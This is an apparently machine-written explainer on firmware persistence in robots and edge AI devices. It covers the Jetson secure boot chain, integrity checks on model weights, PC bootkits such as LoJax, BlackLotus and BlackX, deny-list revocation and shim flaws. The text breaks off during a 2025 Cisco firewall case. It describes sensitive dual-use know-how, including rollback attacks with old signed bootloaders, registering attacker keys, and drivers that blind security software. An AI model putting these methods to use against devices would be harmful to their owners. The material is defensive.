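# Firmware Persistence in Robots and Edge AI Devices

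## What lies beneath the model, and what a reinstall leaves in place

Firmware persistence means that an intruder's code survives in a device's chips after the owner replaces the software above it. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards institute NIST, defines firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. Almost every electronic device contains some firmware, and robots and edge AI devices contain a lot. An edge AI device is a camera, drone or factory sensor that runs an AI model on the spot instead of sending its data to a data centre. An implant is code that an intruder places in such a device to run there persistently.

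The model layer of these machines consists of the weights, which are the numbers a neural network learned in training, and the software that runs them. All of it sits on the main drive as ordinary files, so replacing the model means copying files. Reimaging goes further and overwrites the operating system and the files with a clean copy. Spring and Radesky write in *A Call to Action*, a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, that most incident responders then treat the machine as clean. But reimaging removes an intruder's code only if that code was in the operating system or files that it overwrites.

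### Where a robot keeps its code

The main computer alone has four places for firmware. NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers used in many robots, are a convenient example because the company publishes documentation on how they start up.

The processor chip contains the boot ROM, the first code the processor runs. The manufacturer fixes this code in the silicon, and nobody can change it afterwards, not even NVIDIA. The chip also contains fuses, which are one-time switches. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* states that a fuse bit can go from 0 to 1 but never back. A fuse value of 1 (binary 001) can still become 3 (011) or 5 (101), but not 4 (100), which would require clearing the lowest bit. Fuses are therefore a good place to store settings that an intruder must not be able to undo, such as whose signature the chip should accept.

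The boot flash, a small rewritable memory chip next to the processor, holds early boot code. The operating system, the applications and the model are on the main drive, which is a separate part, so wiping the drive does not change the boot flash. NVIDIA's *Partition Configuration* puts the boot partitions on a QSPI NOR flash chip for all the Orin and Thor modules in its table. The operating system goes on built-in eMMC storage in the AGX Orin modules, on an SD card, USB drive or NVMe drive in the smaller Orin products, and on an NVMe drive in the Thor developer kit.

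Besides its main computer, a device has peripheral controllers, which are processors inside parts such as drives, cameras, motors and sensors, each with its own firmware. A motor controller, for example, runs a program that turns a command like "bend the knee to forty degrees" into electric currents. In *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a NIST draft on PCs, servers and network equipment, Regenscheid (2017) counted "tens or hundreds of microcontrollers" with programmable firmware in some systems. Robots also have controllers for their moving parts. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, has motor controllers, battery and power management, radios and several sensors besides its computers.

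*Platform Firmware Resiliency*, a guide to protecting boot firmware, explains that a peripheral may manage its own firmware storage or keep its firmware on the flash chip that holds the system firmware. In the second case, the system firmware loads it into the peripheral. Rewriting the boot flash replaces firmware stored on that chip but leaves firmware in a motor's own memory unchanged. The two kinds of part may look the same from the outside, so the person cleaning the machine needs the maker's documentation to tell them apart.

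### From power-on to a loaded model

NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano Boot Flow* describes each stage of a module's start-up, such as when someone presses the power button on a robot that contains one.

A small security controller inside the chip starts as soon as the processor resets, and its ROM holds the keys for authenticating and decrypting what follows. The boot ROM also starts, initializes the boot storage and reads a configuration table, of which the storage can hold up to four copies. The table gives the size, load address and hash (a short fingerprint of a file) of the next programs. The boot ROM loads those programs, checks them and halts. All the code that has run up to this point is in read-only memory, so nobody can rewrite it.

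The next program, MB1, comes from the boot flash. It sets up the main memory and the power supply, then loads firmware for other processors on the chip and the program that runs after it. NVIDIA owns MB1, signs and encrypts it with its own key, and gives robot makers only the finished binary, which they can configure but not alter. Anyone who gains write access to the boot flash can overwrite MB1, but only NVIDIA can produce a different version that the chip will accept.

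MB2 comes next, also from the boot flash, and continues the start-up. When a technician connects another computer to flash new software, a version of MB2 receives the images and writes them to storage. The robot maker installs MB2 and, if the device has the maker's key in its fuses, signs it.

Next, UEFI, the standard design for boot firmware on PCs, servers and some edge computers, also runs from the boot flash. It finds an operating system and starts it. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its version, so a robot maker can build and install a modified one. An intruder with write access can try to do the same, but whether the modified copy runs depends on the signature checks.

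UEFI then starts the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system and the first program to come from the main drive. Anyone with administrator rights on the robot can usually replace the kernel and everything that loads after it. Linux loads its drivers, the robot's control software starts, and a program opens the file of weights, copies it into memory and passes it to the graphics processor. By then, five programs on the main processor chip (the boot ROM, MB1, MB2, UEFI and the kernel) have had control, and the first four did not come from the drive. The controllers in the motors, the battery and the sensors have meanwhile typically started from their own memory, without help from the main computer.

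The order is stable across product generations. NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Boot Flow* lists the same stage names for the newer Thor module, and a security controller again holds the keys.

### What each remedy reaches

The table below is an illustration based on an imaginary robot. The robot's main board carries the processor, the boot flash and a radio with its own memory. An NVMe drive plugs into the board. The motors, the battery and the LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) each have a controller with its own flash memory. "Yes" means the remedy overwrites or replaces the code in that part. The reinstall wipes the whole drive. The new board comes with fresh firmware, and the technician moves the old drive to it.

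| Part, and where its code sits | Replace the model | Reinstall the operating system | Replace the drive | Rewrite the boot flash | Replace the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and the software that runs them (main drive) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Operating system (main drive) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The drive's own controller (inside the drive) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
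| MB1, MB2 and UEFI (boot flash) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Boot ROM and fuses (processor chip) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Radio controller (main board) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Motor controllers (in the motors) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Battery controller (in the battery pack) | No | No | No | No | No |
| LiDAR controller (in the sensor) | No | No | No | No | No |

Carrying out all five remedies would still leave the old code in the motors, the battery and the LiDAR. Each of those parts needs its own firmware update, if the supplier offers a tool for that, or has to be replaced.

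On real machines, some of the cells change. Where the main drive is eMMC storage on the computer module, replacing the drive means replacing the module. "We reflashed it" may also mean several things, depending on which layout file was used. For the AGX Orin, NVIDIA lists one layout file that covers both the boot flash and the main storage, but for the Thor developer kit it lists a separate file for each. A technician who flashes the Thor kit with only the main storage file reinstalls the operating system but leaves the boot code unchanged.

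Boot flash is also harder to repair than its column suggests. Regenscheid calls repair challenging because a machine needs its firmware to run, and after a bad enough attack the original manufacturer may have to reprogram the device. A rewriting tool that runs on top of the suspect firmware also relies on that firmware to remove it. An external programmer, or a start-up mode that begins from the boot ROM, avoids this dependence.

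Spring and Radesky sort malicious code in UEFI by what it outlives:

- Some of it survives a reboot. Their example is BlackLotus, a bootkit (an implant that runs during start-up, before the operating system) for Windows PCs. Turning the machine off and on does not remove it.
- Some survives a reinstallation of the operating system, and so slips past the usual definition of a clean device.
- Some survives the replacement of a part. Code in a component on the motherboard, or in the flash memory of an add-on card, is still there after someone has fitted a new hard drive. A device in this state "basically needs to be thrown away rather than repaired".

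In the imaginary robot, an implant in the operating system's files survives a reboot but not a reinstall or a new drive, while an implant in the boot flash survives all three. The advice to throw the device away seems too strong for the boot flash if the owner can rewrite it from outside. It makes much more sense when the supplier of a part gives customers no way to read or replace the part's firmware.

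CISA's scale covers UEFI, but the same reasoning applies to peripheral controllers. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry on malicious component firmware, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces. According to the entry, such firmware can survive a hard disk re-image and evade checks that run on the host computer, and components may lack the integrity checking that the main firmware has.

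### Hashes, signatures and the secure boot chain

If intruders can write to places that a reinstall doesn't overwrite, the device needs a way to detect the changes. Nearly all detection methods rely on two tools.

A hash function H takes a file of any length and returns a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A device that has the correct hash of a file can therefore check whether its own copy is intact. This check won't detect an intruder who changes both the file and the stored hash.

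Digital signatures remove most of that difficulty. The maker generates a pair of keys. The private key stays with the maker, and the public key goes into the device. For a program *m*, the maker computes a signature

*s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

and ships *s* along with *m*. The device hashes the program it has received and computes

Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*),

which comes out true only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that program. The public key needn't be secret. It only has to be the right one, and the device has to keep it where an intruder can't swap it for another.

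Secure boot repeats this check. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) describes it as a chain in which each boot image verifies the next, and a single failed verification halts start-up.

1. In the factory, the robot maker generates a key pair, burns a hash of the public key into the fuses and signs the boot code with the private key.
2. At power-on, the read-only code in the chip takes the public key that accompanies the boot code, hashes it and compares the result with the fuses. If an intruder has supplied a different key, the two values differ and the start-up stops.
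3. With the key established, the same read-only code verifies the signature on the boot code and lets it run.
4. The code now running verifies the next program before handing over, and so on as far as the bootloader, the program that prepares the machine and starts the operating system.
5. The bootloader here is UEFI, which has its own set of keys and uses them to authenticate the operating system.

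The keys change at the last step, which is easy to miss. According to NVIDIA, the fuse-based part of the chain ends at the bootloader, and UEFI secure boot has to be turned on separately. A robot maker could burn the fuses correctly but leave UEFI secure boot off, and ship a robot that verifies its bootloader and then starts any operating system it finds.

The chain is only as sound as its first link. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* states that each layer guarantees the trustworthiness of the next, starting from the root. With the boot ROM as stage 0, stage 3 is genuine if stage 2 was genuine and checked it properly. Stage 2 depends on stage 1 in the same way, and stage 1 depends on stage 0. No earlier stage can check stage 0, the root of trust, so every later check assumes that it is correct.

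An intruder who controls stage 2 also controls the code that checks stage 3, and can skip the check. Stages 0 and 1 are unaffected, but everything from stage 2 upwards is in doubt. A flaw in the boot ROM therefore compromises the whole chain, while one in the operating system compromises only the top, and no update can repair the ROM because nobody can rewrite it. Verification also can't start if the maker never burned the fuses, because the boot ROM then has no maker's key to compare with. The maker may leave the fuses unburned deliberately or by oversight, and the robot's buyer can't tell from outside.

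Even when every stage of the chain works correctly, secure boot controls only what runs, not what gets written to the flash. An intruder with access to the boot flash can still corrupt it so that the robot won't start. That is far better than starting with an implant, but it still leaves the owner without a working robot.

The other limit is that a signature shows who approved a program, not whether the program is harmless or up to date. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, list as the gap remaining after authenticated boot that an approved program may itself be malicious. The more common problem is an old program that its maker signed before anyone found the vulnerability in it. Spring and Radesky explain that BlackLotus puts back a vulnerable version of a file and then exploits it. The defence is revocation, which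 means blocking a program that was validly signed but is no longer trusted. Revocation takes planning when the keys depend on fuses, since nobody can reset a fuse to make room for a new key. The Jetson Thor has room for sixteen public keys, and a maker can revoke the first fifteen.

Some devices also use measured boot, in which each stage records a hash of the next stage but does not block it from running. In remote attestation, the device sends a signed report of those hashes to another machine, which checks them.

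None of this automatically extends to the peripheral controllers. A TechTarget article on NIST's guidelines gives the example of a hard disk controller with its own microcontroller and firmware, where the disk controller and the host computer may each need an independent chain of trust for recovery. A robot has many such parts, so a motor controller can accept any firmware sent to it even when secure boot works correctly on the main computer.

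### Why the weights need a check of their own

The secure boot chain in the Jetson example stops at the operating system. An application later loads the model weights from an ordinary file, which no earlier stage has verified. A device can therefore pass every signature check at boot and still load a model that someone has altered.

Even Apple's much stricter platform leaves a gap. Its devices keep the operating system on a sealed volume and verify the seal at start-up. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) studied the models that Apple ships inside its systems and saw no further check on the weight files when a program loads them. On a virtual iPhone whose protections they had removed, a very small change to one weight file altered the model's output on most of their test inputs. The attack is not easy, because the experiment needed control over the start-up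 process, and on an ordinary iPhone a change to the sealed volume would not outlast a reboot. But Apple also delivers some models as downloads stored outside the sealed volume, so the seal does not protect them. Weights that a robot keeps in a normal writable folder also lack this protection.

As before, the remedy is to hash the model file and verify a signature on the hash before loading it. This can add little time. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) tested such a check on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, using "knowledge packs" (collections of text that a model consults) rather than model weights. Verifying the signature and hashes took a median of 4.4 milliseconds over twenty runs, against about 2.7 seconds to load the pack with the small model that searches it, so the check added less than 0.2 percent to the loading time. Weights are often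 far larger, and hashing time grows with file size. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) addresses this by doing the work on the graphics processor, and builds the check into the loading step of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

In the Raspberry Pi experiment, the check rejected a modified passage, an index from a different build and a pack from an unknown signer. But it accepted an older pack in place of the current one, a re-issued copy of the current version, an expired pack, a pack built for a different search model, and two packs signed with a revoked key. Most of these problems also occur in secure boot. A model check needs version numbers and a list of revoked keys as well as a signature, and that list is hard to keep current on a device that is rarely online.

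Encrypting a model's weights is no substitute for checking their integrity. *Tessera* (2026) describes a way to feed encrypted weights to an AI accelerator at nearly full speed. The design keeps the weights secret but lacks an integrity check, which the paper calls a "security-critical gap". Someone able to write to the memory chips could alter the encrypted data, and the accelerator would compute with the altered weights without detecting the change. The paper proposes adding a tree of hashes whose top value is stored in a protected part of the chip. The design also depends on a verified boot chain, because firmware sets up the barriers that protect the weights.

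That dependence is general, so a clean model is no evidence about the layers below it. To check the model, a program requests the file from the operating system, which reads it from the drive through the drive's controller. Compromised code at any of these points could supply the genuine file for the check and something else afterwards, so the hash would match even though the robot isn't using the file that was checked.

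Suppose, though, that the weights in memory are exactly the maker's. One can write the robot's behaviour as

*u* = A(*f*<sub>w</sub>(S(*x*)))

where *x* is the scene in front of the robot, S is everything that turns the scene into data (the sensor, its firmware, the drivers), *f*<sub>w</sub> is the model with weights *w*, A is everything that turns the model's output into motion, and *u* is what the robot does. A hash of the weights settles *w*. It leaves S and A entirely open, along with the hardware and software that compute *f*. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, list the corresponding effects of malicious firmware on edge devices: it can intercept communications, alter sensor data on its way to the model, or redirect the model's execution. Oesch and colleagues make a related point about devices that pair a processor with a separate AI accelerator. Measuring only the processor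 gives no information about the accelerator, and an accelerator that works correctly can't prevent tampering with the data before it arrives or with the results after they leave.

The robot's behaviour may not reveal the cause either. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that worn parts and drifting calibration can corrupt sensing and control much as deliberate firmware manipulation does, and that the effects of both can spread to perception and planning. A robot that veers left may have a tampered motor controller or a worn bearing, and reinstalling the model fixes neither.

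## Implants in PC firmware and bootloaders, from LoJax to BlackX

Most public evidence on implants that run before the operating system comes from Windows PCs. Among the best-known cases, LoJax, MoonBounce and CosmicStrand sat in the boot flash, the motherboard chip that holds UEFI. BlackLotus and BlackX sit on the main drive, mostly in the boot partition, a small area from which UEFI loads the operating system's first program.

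An implant in the boot partition is less persistent than one in the boot flash, because wiping the whole drive destroys the partition but not the flash. It is easier to install, though, since anyone with administrator rights can write to the partition without touching the chip. Secure boot is supposed to keep unapproved code in the partition from running, but BlackLotus and BlackX both bypassed it with an old Microsoft boot program whose signature was still valid.

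### Three implants in the boot flash

In 2018, the Slovak security company ESET reported LoJax, the first UEFI implant that researchers had caught in a real attack. Trend Micro's *LoJax UEFI Rootkit Used in Cyberespionage* lists the targets as organizations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. The name plays on LoJack, a legitimate anti-theft program. LoJax came with tools that modify a machine's firmware, so the intruders could install it from inside a running PC. Every time the machine started, the implant put malware on the drive and made it run, so malware that had been deleted would return after the next restart. ESET attributed LoJax to Sednit, the Russian espionage group also known as Fancy Bear, mainly because other Sednit tools were found on the same machines.

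In 2020 the Russian security company Kaspersky found a second firmware implant in a campaign against diplomats and members of NGOs. Kaspersky could not confidently link the campaign to any known group.

MoonBounce, the third of these implants, first appeared in spring 2021, according to B2B Cyber Security's report on Kaspersky's findings. B2B Cyber Security notes that such implants are very hard to remove and largely hidden from security products. When Kaspersky published the case in early 2022, it had found the firmware implant only once. It attributed MoonBounce with considerable confidence to APT41, a Chinese-speaking espionage group.

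Kaspersky also reported CosmicStrand later in 2022. According to VOI's *CosmicStrand*, the victims were individual users of Windows PCs, not companies or organizations. Kaspersky linked it to a previously unknown Chinese-language group and did not know what the group wanted. Private individuals are unusual victims for such a laborious attack. This may be partly because a security company mostly sees machines that run its own products, so its list of victims is a sample of its customers. The same bias may affect the single MoonBounce case.

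All three implants survive restarting the machine, reinstalling the operating system and replacing the drive. Removing them requires rewriting the boot flash, preferably from outside the machine, or replacing the main board.

UEFI secure boot gives little protection against these implants, because the code that does the checking is itself part of UEFI. After MoonBounce, Kaspersky recommended Boot Guard, an Intel feature which can protect better because the processor verifies the first firmware code before running it, much as the Jetson's boot ROM does. Boot Guard works only if the PC's maker has turned it on, and it protects only the parts of the flash that it covers. Kaspersky also recommended regular firmware updates and security software that can detect firmware tampering.

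### BlackLotus, a bootkit for sale

The flash implants looked like the work of well-resourced spies, but BlackLotus was advertised for sale on cybercrime forums in late 2022. Vulners gives the price as $5,000, plus $200 for each new version. The program was just 80 kilobytes. Scott Scheferman of Eclypsium, a firmware security company, called BlackLotus a bit of a "leap" in ease of use and accessibility.

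ESET found BlackLotus through its least hidden part, a downloader that ran inside Windows like ordinary malware. ESET's Martin Smolár said in CXO Insight ME that the investigation began in late 2022 with a few hits on the downloader in data sent back by ESET's products. According to ESET's research site, WeLiveSecurity (2023), code patterns in those samples led to six BlackLotus installers, which led to the rest of the execution chain. ESET might have noticed nothing if the buyers had only kept the malware in the boot partition and not run the downloader.

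According to Packet Storm's *Stealthy UEFI Malware Bypassing Secure Boot Enabled By Unpatchable Windows Flaw*, the code contains no name for the bootkit or its creators. ESET concluded that the bootkit was almost certainly the kit on sale in the forums, which identifies the product but not the people who made it. Anyone with the money could buy it, so each buyer chose the victims. The program avoids computers in seven countries (Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Romania, Russia and Ukraine). Such a list may be a clue to where the sellers live, but anyone can copy one.

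BlackLotus was the first bootkit in real use to bypass secure boot on fully updated Windows 10 and 11 machines. It exploited Baton Drop, a logic flaw in the Windows boot program, which UEFI starts first on a Windows PC. The flaw let BlackLotus remove secure boot's functions from the start-up sequence and then register its own signing key on the machine.

Many versions of Linux start through shim, a small bootloader that Microsoft has signed so that ordinary PCs will run it. Shim lets a machine's owner register extra keys, called Machine Owner Keys, and then accepts programs signed with one of them. Once an intruder's key is registered, the intruder's boot programs pass the check too.

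Baton Drop's severity score is only 4.4 out of 10, because an intruder needs administrator rights or physical access to exploit it. Such scores rate each flaw in isolation. An organization that patches the highest scores first would have put Baton Drop far down its list, even though it lets an intruder who is already inside stay there.

### BlackX and the diplomats

Four years after BlackLotus went on sale, Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) described BlackX, a closely related bootkit. According to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026), the attacks took place in early 2026 and hit diplomatic bodies of Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. Kaspersky did not say how many victims there were.

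The intruders used BlackX to persist and hide in networks they had already entered, after gaining administrator rights there. Kaspersky did not specify how they got in. Antipov (2026) describes the later stages of the attack in *Хакеры воскресили опаснейший буткит BlackLotus. Новый BlackX научился обходить защиту Windows*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab.

The intruders brought an installer and a separate encrypted container. The working parts were all in the container, so an analyst with only the installer would have found almost nothing suspicious. Together, the two components placed files on the Windows and boot partitions, exploited Baton Drop and registered the intruders' own key. Kaspersky called the method "remarkably similar" to that of BlackLotus.

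The bootkit then loaded a driver into the Windows kernel. The driver tried to blind security software by disabling the mechanisms it uses to monitor running programs and by interfering with the event log that Windows keeps for it. The driver also protected the implant's own files, so that anyone who tried to open one got the Windows calculator instead. Some of its routines were specific to Kaspersky and Avast products.

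The last stage was espionage. Kaspersky found a remote-access program that received commands and sent out stolen files through Google Drive, OneDrive and Yandex Disk, where the traffic looks like normal office work. The intruders launched a second component through a legitimate program disguised as Google Update.

Kaspersky says its products blocked the attempt to disable them with the driver, which cut the attack short. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but its account does explain how the bootkit was discovered, since the attempt to disable the antivirus exposed the intruders. As with BlackLotus, the discovery began with behaviour inside Windows.

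The attribution of BlackX is weaker than that of MoonBounce. Owen (2026), in *What the BlackX bootkit means for patched Windows PCs*, reports that Kaspersky attributed it to APT41 with medium confidence. The driver's certificate belonged to a small Chinese company, but intruders often steal or buy certificates, so the certificate alone is weak evidence. If both attributions are right, the same group hid an implant in the boot flash in 2021 and in the boot partition in 2026.

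The Hacker News writes that the source code of BlackLotus was never public, but Owen and WinFuture's *UEFI-Bootkit umgeht Secure Boot auf gepatchten Windows-Systemen* (2026) both describe an incomplete leak, which Owen dates to July 2023. A leak seems more likely, because Kaspersky's argument depends on it. BlackX contains code that is missing from the leaked files but present in some BlackLotus samples, so Kaspersky thinks its developers either reverse-engineered BlackLotus or bought its source code.

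An owner who discovers one of these implants has quite different options depending on where it sits.

| Remedy | LoJax, MoonBounce, CosmicStrand (boot flash) | BlackLotus, BlackX (boot partition) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the PC | Implant stays | Implant stays |
| Reinstall Windows, leaving the boot partition alone | Implant stays | Implant can stay |
| Wipe the whole drive and reinstall | Implant stays | Implant goes, registered key can stay |
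| Fit a new drive | Implant stays | Implant goes, registered key can stay |
| Rewrite the boot flash | Implant goes | Files on the drive stay |

The registered key is easy to overlook because wiping the drive does not delete it. Machine Owner Keys are stored on the main board, in the memory that holds the firmware's settings. A leftover key does nothing by itself, but if the intruder returns, a program signed with it may still pass the check. Cleaning the machine therefore includes removing any keys the owner does not recognize.

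### Why the patch did not block the old program

Antipov reports that the infected PCs had all the necessary updates, yet they were still vulnerable to Baton Drop, a flaw Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. Kaspersky's researchers had first assumed that the administrators had neglected their updates.

The reason lies in what secure boot actually compares. UEFI keeps an allow list of certificates whose signatures it accepts, and a deny list of certificates and individual programs that it must reject. Take a program *m* whose signature *s* traces back to certificate *c*. In simplified form, UEFI runs *m* only if four conditions hold:

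1. Verify(*c*, H(*m*), *s*) is true
2. *c* is on the allow list
3. *c* is not on the deny list
4. H(*m*) is not on the deny list

Microsoft's patch put a corrected boot program *m*′ on the drive. Many copies of the old program *m* still existed elsewhere, and the patch changed none of the four conditions for it. Its signature was still valid, so an intruder with administrator rights could put a copy in the boot partition and have UEFI start it. Returning to an older, approved version in this way is called a rollback attack.

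Only a new entry on the deny list closes that route. NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) explained this three years before Kaspersky's report. It said that Microsoft had fixed the boot program's logic but had not issued a patch to revoke trust in the unfixed copies, and that administrators should not consider the threat fully remedied. Microsoft later provided a revocation. It adds the certificate used to trust the vulnerable programs, Windows Production PCA 2011, to the deny list, so that condition 3 fails for all of them. But installing the Windows updates did not activate the revocation. An administrator had to change system settings, update the trusted certificates and start a separate task, and nobody had done so on the diplomats' PCs.

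The certificate expired on October 19, 2026, a few days before Kaspersky's report came out. Microsoft can no longer use it for new signatures, but earlier signatures still pass because none of the four conditions contains a date. Kaspersky stressed that the vulnerable programs continue to load until somebody puts the certificate on the deny list. Enforcing the expiry date in UEFI would have been worse, because every PC whose boot program still relied on that certificate would have failed to start on October 20. An intruder with administrator rights could also have evaded the check by setting the clock back.

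Kaspersky's researchers suspect that the intruders copied BlackLotus because "few organizations realized the importance of manually activating the Baton Drop patch". It is hard to blame only the administrators, since WinFuture points out that such extra steps after an update are unusual, and an inventory that only counts installed updates would have listed these PCs as protected. To confirm that a PC is protected, an administrator has to check whether the revocation is active.

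Revoking the old Windows boot program can prevent a BlackX infection, but it does not clean a PC that is already infected, because the intruders' own key remains in place.

### Why owners hesitate to revoke

Adding the Windows Production PCA 2011 certificate to the deny list blocks harmful programs that depend on it, but also useful ones, such as those on old installation disks and rescue drives. According to Antipov, Microsoft chose to revoke the certificate in stages because an automatic revocation could have disrupted PCs with several operating systems, outdated recovery tools or incompatible boot components. Microsoft had not yet completed the enforcement stage when Kaspersky published.

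Suppose an office has two hundred PCs and a rescue drive from 2021 that depends on the old certificate. The administrator activates the revocation on every PC, and they all start normally because they have the new boot program. Months later one of them breaks down, and the rescue drive won't start on it. Reinstalling Windows would not make the drive work again, because the deny list is stored on the main board rather than the disk. The administrator can avoid this by making a new rescue drive beforehand, but has to know that the old one depends on the certificate.

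CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), a notice from the US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, recommends updating the trusted boot programs and the allow list before the deny list. Updating the deny list first may cause a PC to reject its newly updated boot components. CERT/CC advises vendors and administrators to test thoroughly before any broad rollout, and Owen suggests starting with a small group of machines.

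So the owner weighs a small but immediate risk of breaking machines against an attack that may never happen. Hesitation is understandable for most home users but much harder to defend for a foreign ministry, because espionage groups do target ministries, and a PC that fails to start in a planned test takes an afternoon to fix.

The deny list can also block a single program by its hash instead of revoking a whole certificate. This leaves other programs unaffected but requires an entry for every vulnerable version. The shim project introduced a scheme called SBAT, in which each boot component carries a version number and the machine rejects any component below a set minimum. Raising the minimum by one can block a whole generation of old programs. Microsoft has a similar scheme for its own components. Neither scheme helps with programs that predate it and carry no number.

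### Forgotten bootloaders and built-in shells

ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) found this problem in eleven old versions of shim, all 0.9 or earlier, which had valid Microsoft signatures and were open to attacks that bypass secure boot. The shim project had fixed the flaws long before. But various companies had made their own copies of shim for their products and never updated them, and nobody had added the old copies to the deny list.

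CERT/CC's list of products includes releases of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, CentOS and Oracle Linux, PC diagnostic software, a program for wiping drives, and the system on which Finnish students take their final school exams. PCs without any of these products can also be at risk, because an intruder can bring a copy of the old shim to any machine that accepts Microsoft's certificate for third-party boot programs, whatever its operating system. ESET estimates that most UEFI machines accept it, though Windows 11 Secured-core PCs should have it off by default. The old shims also start other bootloaders that may have known flaws of their own, so fixing a single bug in shim would not have been enough.

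The remedy is again to add hashes to the deny list, one for each of the eleven programs. ESET reported the programs to CERT/CC on February 16, 2026. The parties first planned the revocation for May, then moved it to June 9, when Microsoft released it with its monthly updates. ESET waited until July 14 to publish the details, which gave owners five weeks to install the new list. The July revision of CERT/CC's notice still listed 34 of the 38 vendors as "unknown", meaning that CERT/CC had no confirmed answer on whether their products were vulnerable. The question can be hard to answer. The firmware maker AMI replied that its firmware contains none of the old shims, but that machines with this firmware can still load them because it carries Microsoft's certificate.

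In September 2026, CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass* described a different class of weakness, which the deny list does not address. It involves the UEFI shell, a command-line tool for diagnosing a machine before its operating system starts. Many manufacturers leave a copy in the boot flash for their service staff. The shell can read and change the machine's memory, so manufacturers normally prevent it from starting while secure boot is on. Stas Lyakhov of Eclypsium showed that these precautions fail on some machines. An intruder who can change the boot settings on those machines can start the shell and use it to bypass secure boot.

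Here the risky program, the shell, comes with the machine as part of its firmware. Insyde, another firmware maker, told CERT/CC that some areas of system code may run without a signature while secure boot is on. It expects most of its customers to be safe because they do not put the shell in those areas, but a few chose to. Correcting the faulty precaution requires a firmware update from the machine's maker, which often needs the maker's own tools and doesn't come with the operating system's updates. CERT/CC also recommends watching for unauthorized changes to the boot settings.

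AMI, Insyde, Gigabyte and Cisco confirmed that they had affected products, Intel and Phoenix reported none, and the other sixteen vendors were listed as "unknown". Cisco's affected products include its UCS servers and the appliances built on them, so the problem extends beyond PCs. CERT/CC had already warned in June of a related class, in which vendors sign stand-alone diagnostic tools that expose similar capabilities. The deny list can block those tools because they are separate, signed programs.

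### What applies to edge devices

Much of BlackX is specific to Windows. Its driver, its tampering with the event log and the calculator trick would do nothing on a Linux robot. Baton Drop is a flaw in the Windows boot program, and the manual steps that the diplomats' administrators missed are also for Windows.

Bootkits can also target Linux devices, which, like Windows PCs, run boot code before the operating system's defences start. ESET names Bootkitty, which it analysed as the first UEFI bootkit for Linux, among the kinds of malware that the old shims could let in. *BOOTKITTY*, by Lee, Kwon and colleagues, presents a research bootkit against "modern operating systems" in general.

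Whether an edge device is vulnerable to the attacks described here depends mainly on its allow list. Many industrial computers have PC processors and firmware, and include Microsoft's certificates even if they never run Windows. None of the four conditions involves the installed operating system. UEFI on such a machine may accept an old shim and, if the Windows certificate is on the list, the old Windows boot program. The owner of a Linux-only device can remove the Windows certificate because nothing on the device needs it. The third-party certificate is harder to remove because Linux often starts through a shim that relies on it.

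A Windows PC can receive new deny list entries with its monthly updates, but a Linux camera or robot gets them only if its maker or owner arranges it. CERT/CC recommends updating the deny list on all UEFI systems and names a Linux tool that checks whether the update is present.

On devices with ARM processors, such as robots built on NVIDIA's Jetson, the maker decides which keys UEFI accepts, and bootloaders for PC processors normally do not run at all, so the eleven shims are no threat. Rollback is still a threat, because the robot maker will have signed old bootloaders, and some of them will have flaws. Like Microsoft, the maker has to keep track of every version it ever signed and block the flawed ones without stopping its customers' machines, but it has fewer resources to do this.

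Two of the trade-offs are also worse for robots than for PCs. The exploit behind BlackLotus and BlackX required administrator rights or physical access, and it is easier to get physical access to a delivery robot on a pavement than to a PC in an embassy. If a revocation goes wrong on an office PC, a technician can walk over with a rescue drive, but a camera on a mast or a robot at a remote site stays out of service until somebody travels there.

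## The Cisco firewall implant of 2025 and the models it did not reach

The intruders behind BlackLotus and BlackX needed an old signed program to get past secure boot. A group that attacked Cisco firewalls in 2025 did not, because the models it got into had no secure boot. Other models in the same series did have it, and at first Cisco saw no implants on them. This difference is harder to interpret than it seems, though it resembles the result of a natural experiment on whether secure boot works.

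A firewall is a computer that filters traffic between an organization's network and the internet. The models in this case belong to Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA) 5500-X series and can also run a VPN, which lets staff log in remotely. Like many robots and smart cameras, these firewalls are closed appliances. The owner installs the maker's software as a whole and usually can't add an antivirus program.

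### From the first call to publication

According to Cisco (2025), several government agencies that help public bodies deal with intrusions asked it in May 2025 to help investigate attacks on ASA 5500-X firewalls that offered VPN services over the web. Cisco assigned a full-time team, which gave affected customers versions of the firewall software with extra detection, studied recorded network traffic and analysed firmware extracted from infected devices. The team found the flaw that the intruders had used to get in.

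The intruders turned off logging, intercepted administrators' commands and deliberately crashed firewalls to prevent diagnosis, so the devices' own output was unreliable. Extracted firmware is better evidence because an analyst can examine it on another machine.

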